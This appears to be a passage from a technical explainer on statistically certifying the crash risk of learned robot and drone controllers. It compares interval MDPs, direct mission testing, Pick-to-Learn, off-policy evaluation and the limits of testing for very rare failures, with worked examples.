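Suppose a robot must repeatedly return to its charging station through a door that opens with an unknown probability at each attempt. As with the coin that might be unable to land heads, the guaranteed probability of getting through is 1 if the lower end of the door's interval is 0.001, but 0 if the lower end is 0, because the door could then stay shut forever.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every interval either has a lower bound above zero or contains only zero. Nature can then change the probabilities but not which transitions are possible. In an unstable interval MDP, nature can also remove transitions.

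The robust backup handles both cases when computing the probability of reaching a goal or a crash. The difference matters for requirements about behaviour over an infinite run, such as returning to the charger again and again. In an ordinary MDP, the standard method finds the parts of the model where a controller can satisfy the requirement with certainty, then maximises the probability of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues prove that this still works for stable interval MDPs, and they tested it on models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

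The same method can fail for unstable interval MDPs. In one of their examples, a controller that always repeats the same action satisfies the requirement with probability at least 2/3, but no controller can guarantee a probability of more than 1/3 of reaching a part of the model where success is certain. Nature can keep the controller out of that part by sending it back to the same state every time, but returning there forever also satisfies the requirement. Unstable models therefore require solving a full game between controller and nature, which is computationally harder.

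The choice of statistical interval can determine which kind of model the analyst gets. With two crashes in 200 visits, the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at about 0.001 and Hoeffding's starts at 0. For a transition that does not appear in the data, both start at 0.

Bahmani and colleagues write that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability. This is true only if the analyst leaves out every unobserved transition, which amounts to declaring it impossible. The data can't justify this without p_min or knowledge of which transitions are possible. Schnitzer and colleagues mention that when the possible transitions are known, another common approach is to replace a lower limit of 0 with a very small positive number, which then serves as an assumed p_min for those transitions.

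### Conditions that void a certificate

All of these guarantees assume that the robot is an MDP with the listed states. Kearns and Singh caution that their own results assume the learner can observe the state, which they say may be impractical for some problems. If the recorded state leaves out something that affects the next step, that step can also depend on earlier history, and the same state-action pair can have different crash probabilities at different times.

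Suppose the robot crashes with probability 0.001 per step when its brakes are cool and 0.02 when they are hot, but the model doesn't include brake temperature. The engineers let the robot rest between trials, so the brakes are always cool. There is a 37% chance that it completes 1,000 steps without a crash and gets the certificate with a limit of 13.9%. In continuous service the brakes stay hot, and 64% of its 50-step missions end in a crash. More trials with cool brakes would only lower the certified limit further.

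Dividing a continuous system into regions can create the same problem. If the analyst just counts moves between regions, the result depends on where in each region the test runs fell. The box methods avoid this by covering every point in a region, but they require assumptions about the equations of motion or the Lipschitz constant. If the assumed Lipschitz constant is too low, the boxes are too small and the certificate is invalid.

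A change in the environment also voids the certificate, since the old data contain no information about the new probabilities. An engineer who can bound the size of the change can widen the intervals to account for it. For example, 14,904 crash-free visits on a dry floor certify a mission risk of at most 1%. If a wet floor adds at most 0.001 to the crash probability per step, the mission's risk bound rises to 5.8%. The dry-floor data support the 1% bound, but the 0.001 limit has to come from another source.

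If the data come from a simulator, the certificate applies to the simulator. Badings and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch on a simulated drone with an assumed mass of 1 kg and a true mass that ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. The drone had to reach a given position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. They divided its positions and speeds into 480 regions, used 20,000 noise samples, and made the noise almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass.

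A controller counted as unsafe for a given starting state if its simulated success rate was below the certified probability. With an interval MDP built for a mass of exactly 1 kg, the controllers were unsafe for 6% of starting states when the mass was at the extremes of its range. More noise samples could not have corrected this, because the error was in the assumed mass. With the full range of masses included in the boxes, none were unsafe, even for masses somewhat outside the range. The guarantee covers only masses between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, so it still depends on someone weighing the drone or justifying the range in another way.

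## Certifying the controller without guaranteeing the transition model

An interval MDP gives a range for every transition probability, but the customer only wants to know how often one particular controller crashes. An analyst can measure that rate directly by running the finished controller and counting the missions that end in a crash.

### Testing a fixed controller

The controller must stay fixed during the test, and the missions must be independent and be run under the same conditions as in service. The arithmetic is then the same as for repeated visits to one state-action pair, so 299 crash-free missions certify a crash risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

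For the 50-step mission, this takes 14,950 steps, almost the same as the 14,904 visits that the interval MDP required. The totals nearly match because the robot repeats a single action. If p is the crash probability per step, the robot completes a mission with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, so 299 crash-free missions are the same event as 14,950 crash-free visits to one state-action pair. The difference comes from rounding 298.07 missions up to 299.

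If the mission passes through 50 different pairs, the interval MDP needs 34,366 crash-free visits to each pair, or about 1.7 million steps, while direct testing still needs 14,950 steps. The interval MDP needs more because its bound has to cover the case where every pair is as dangerous as that pair's own data allow. Direct testing needs fewer because, if all 50 pairs were that dangerous, the robot would almost certainly have crashed in one of the 299 missions.

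The number of test missions needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Neither does the memory, since the analyst only keeps a count of crashes. Budde and colleagues note that learning a model, by contrast, takes memory that grows with the square of the number of states. Direct testing also works for systems that aren't MDPs in the recorded states. The robot whose hot brakes made it crash in 64% of missions got a certificate because the engineers tested single steps with cool brakes. If they had run whole missions with the brakes as hot as in service, the robot would have had less than a 5% chance of completing even three in a row.

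A model saves data when the customer wants to certify many controllers or missions that share the same transitions. Suppose a mission crosses ten cells in ten steps, with two possible actions in each cell. The table shows how many crash-free steps it takes to certify a crash risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence:

| Controllers to certify | Direct testing | Interval MDP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,990 | 52,720 |
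| 20 | 119,400 | 119,240 |
| All 1,024 | 10.1 million | 119,240 |

The two methods need the same amount of data at 20 controllers because the corridor has 20 state-action pairs. Each further controller needs its own test missions under direct testing, but the model needs no more data. The model can also be used for other missions. The 14,904 visits that certify a 50-step mission at 1% certify a 500-step mission at 9.6%. Tests of 50-step missions cannot certify longer ones unless the analyst assumes that later steps are like earlier ones.

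### Testing several candidates

An analyst who tests several controllers and keeps one that passes needs the same correction as one who keeps the best of 20 actions. If each of 20 controllers crashes in slightly more than 1% of missions, the chance that at least one completes 299 missions without a crash is about 64%. Dividing the error allowance by 20 raises the requirement for each controller from 299 to 597 crash-free missions.

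A less demanding solution is to choose the controller with one set of data and test only that controller on another. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a fifth of the recorded runs to search for a promising candidate and keep the rest for a single safety test. If the candidate fails, their algorithm returns no controller. Because the search doesn't use the test data, it can compare any number of candidates without using up the error allowance.

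This protection covers only one test. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive. They originally bounded the probability of ever accepting an unsafe controller over k rounds at 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05 in each round, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, so the analyst would need a smaller δ to run that many.

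### Pick-to-Learn

Keeping data aside for a test leaves less for designing the controller. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a method that uses all the data for both purposes. The data are independent recordings of whatever makes missions differ, such as the sequence of wind gusts over a whole flight. The method works with any design algorithm and proceeds as follows:

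1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Simulate the controller on every recording outside the training set.
3. If it fails on any of them, move one failed recording, normally the worst, into the training set.
4. Design a new controller from the training set and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the controller succeeds on every recording outside the training set.

The guarantee depends on k, the number of recordings in the final training set. The final controller depends only on these k recordings, and the procedure would have picked the same ones if any of the others had been missing. The others therefore work much like a test that the controller has passed, although the bound must account for the data having determined which recordings were in the test.

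With N recordings in total, the bound on the failure rate is the value of ε above k/N that solves

Nε · P(exactly k failures in N) = δ · P(more than k failures in N)

where both probabilities assume a failure rate of ε. For 299 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.5% if the initial controller succeeds on all of them, compared with 1% for an ordinary test. If the algorithm has to learn from five of the recordings, the bound rises to about 4.6%. Any recordings used to design the initial controller don't count towards N.

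Paccagnan and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to reach a target region within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. Their design algorithm builds an interval MDP and computes the controller with the best worst-case performance. Pick-to-Learn provides the guarantee afterwards, so the intervals don't have to contain the true probabilities. The researchers set the error allowance for the intervals to 0.5, which would be useless for a certificate but gives less cautious controllers.

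The baseline was a standard interval MDP, with Clopper-Pearson intervals and a guarantee for the whole model. Both methods had an overall error allowance of 0.008, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. With 50 wind recordings, the average guaranteed probability of success was above 64% for Pick-to-Learn and 38% for the standard method. Pick-to-Learn also produced controllers that performed better in simulation, particularly with few recordings.

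The drone experiment is good evidence that guaranteeing the whole model wastes data when the customer needs only one controller. It doesn't show that Pick-to-Learn beats a simple held-out test, because it doesn't include one. By the formula above, a guarantee of 64% corresponds to about seven recordings in the training set, plus one for the initial controller. A controller designed in advance from eight recordings and tested once on the other 42 could fail seven of them and still get a guarantee of about 65%. Paccagnan and colleagues included a held-out test in a different problem, predicting where an oscillator will end up. With the same guarantee, the region predicted by Pick-to-Learn was typically about 11% smaller than the one from the held-out test.

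Pick-to-Learn also requires knowing what a new controller would have done under the recorded conditions. The drone's equations of motion are known, so a simulator can replay the same wind with different control inputs. As with other simulator-based guarantees, an error in these equations would invalidate the certificate. A log of the corridor robot can't be replayed with different control inputs. If the robot crashed while driving fast, we can't tell from the log whether it would have crashed while driving slowly.

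An engineer who doesn't like the result can try another design algorithm, but Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the engineer must then multiply δ by the number of attempts. Starting with a very small δ compensates for this and has little downside.

### Improving on the old controller

Sometimes the only data are logs of an older controller, and running the new one before certification is too dangerous. One option is to guarantee only that the new controller is not much worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) defines an approximate safe improvement as a controller whose expected return, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no more than a margin ζ below the old controller's.

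*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced a simple way to do this. The ordinary approach computes the best controller for the count-based estimates, and that controller may favour an action that looked good in only a handful of trials. The safer method sets a minimum visit count for each state-action pair. If a pair falls below the minimum, the new controller must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the old one. The method optimises freely among the other actions.

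Suppose the minimum is 100 visits and the operator drove fast through cell 3 in 2% of 1,000 passes. The log has only 20 fast drives there, so the new controller must also drive fast through cell 3 exactly 2% of the time. In cell 9, where the log has hundreds of visits for both actions, the new controller can pick whichever looks better. A higher minimum gives a smaller margin but leaves the new controller fewer chances to improve.

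The method doesn't need to estimate the risks of rarely tried actions, because the new controller takes them at the same rate as the old one. The resulting guarantee is therefore relative to the old controller. If that controller crashes in 5% of missions, the new one may too, and no amount of data can turn this into a guarantee of 1%. However, the customer can use the log to test directly how safe the old controller is. The setting also uses discounted returns, so later crashes count for less.

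### Estimating a new controller's value from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new controller would perform from runs of an old one. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs that the new controller would have been more likely to produce. For each action in a run, the analyst divides the probability that the new controller would choose it by the probability that the old one would. The weight of the run is the product of these ratios, and the average of the weighted returns estimates the new controller's expected return.

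The transition probabilities cancel out of the weights because they are the same for both controllers. The method therefore needs no transition model, and it works even if the recorded state is incomplete, provided both controllers base their choices on the recorded information. However, the analyst needs to know the old controller's action probabilities.

But the weights can be enormous. Suppose the old controller tosses a fair coin in each of ten cells to decide whether to drive fast, and the new one always drives fast. On average, the old controller drives fast in all ten cells in only one run in 1,024. Such a run gets a weight of 1,024, and every other run gets zero. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends on a tiny share of the logged runs.

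Thomas and colleagues illustrate the effect with the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. From 100,000 runs, they estimated a return of 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The table shows the 95% lower bounds from four inequalities:

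| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (uses the observed variance) | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the whole observed distribution) | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The method caps every weighted return at a threshold, here around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a valid lower bound on the average of the capped returns is also valid for the original returns. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound.

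Even this bound needs a lot of data when the difference between controllers is small. In a simulation of online advertising based on a company's real data, the old controller averaged about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. It took 2 million runs of the old controller to show with 95% confidence that the new one was better.

### The t-test and the concentration bound

The dispute between PAC and large-sample methods recurs in the choice of bound for these weighted returns. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if its error guarantee assumes only that the environment is correctly modelled, and "semi-safe" if it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption. Their concentration bound is safe. Student's t-test is semi-safe because it treats the average return as normally distributed. The bootstrap, which estimates the variability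 of the average by repeatedly resampling the data, is also semi-safe.

The comparison of the three methods used artificial data with a long upper tail, with 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The allowed error rate was 5%. The concentration bound produced no errors, which means it was much lower than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout.

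*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict confidence intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations instead. In the simulations of *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024), the t-test gave the tightest lower bounds with an error rate close to the allowed level, while the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds were sometimes too low to appear on the graph. Thomas and colleagues add that if the environment changes over time, assuming a normal distribution may be a minor error compared with assuming that the environment stays the same.

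This evidence concerns lower bounds on a return, where a long upper tail makes errors less likely. If a small sample misses the rare runs with huge weights, the estimated return and its lower bound are both too low. For a crash probability, the customer needs an upper bound, and missing such runs makes that bound too optimistic.

In the coin-toss example, a log of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no run with ten fast drives. All the weighted crash counts are then zero, and so is their variance, so the t-test gives an upper limit of zero for the new controller's crash probability. The analyst can avoid this error by giving each crash-free mission a return of 1 and calculating a lower bound on the probability of success. For the same log, that bound is zero, which is valid but uninformative. Thomas and colleagues also prove that their lower bound stays valid even if the old controller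 never took some of the new one's actions, because the missing runs can only reduce the estimate.

Counting successes doesn't always make the t-test safe. If nearly all logged runs have similar weights and none ends in a crash, the variance is again close to zero and the lower bound on success is close to 1, whatever the true risk. The approximate bounds proposed in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which bootstrap a learned transition model, have a related weakness. If the log contains no crashes, resampling it can't produce any, so every resampled model has a crash probability of zero unless the analyst builds in some prior risk. The t-test is a sensible choice for advertising, where a wrong decision loses some clicks and the company can reverse it, but it is a poor basis for certifying that crashes are rare.

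### Failures too rare to test for

All these methods need more data as the tolerated risk falls. As with single visits, certifying at 95% confidence that the crash risk is at most one in a million per mission takes about 3 million failure-free missions. No statistical method can reduce this number for an ordinary pass-or-fail test.

Transport safety rules often require much lower failure rates. Guidance for certifying large passenger aircraft requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable, which means about one in a billion per flight hour or less. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours in its most demanding category. Showing these rates by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours for aircraft and 300 million for road vehicles, or roughly 340,000 and 34,000 years for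 a single test unit running day and night. Neither figure is a requirement specifically for learned controllers. Aviation authorities generally judge software by how rigorously its developers specified and checked it, not by a measured failure rate.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't establish such rates for life-critical software. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an analyst starts with no information about the failure rate and a system runs for some period without failing, the probability that it survives another period of the same length is only one half. A thousand failure-free hours are therefore little evidence that the system will run for another million without failing.

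Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers then had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software were updated during that time, the earlier miles might not count as evidence for the new version.

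A model can establish lower failure rates than direct testing with the same number of tests if the rare failure requires several more common events to happen together. Suppose a robot crashes only if its camera, bumper sensor and emergency brake all fail in the same mission, and each fails in 100 of 10,000 separate tests. With the error allowance divided among the three, the upper limit on each component's failure probability is about 0.0123. If the failures are independent, the crash risk is at most about 1.9 in a million per mission. Showing this by direct testing would take about 1.6 million crash-free missions, compared with 30,000 component tests.

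The saving is valid only if the parts fail independently, which the component tests don't check. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to claims that several versions of a program are very unlikely to fail together. If a drop in battery voltage disables all three parts in one mission out of 10,000, the real crash risk is more than 50 times the calculated limit. Running 30,000 complete missions would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one such crash, though that is far too few missions to certify the one-in-a-million rate directly.
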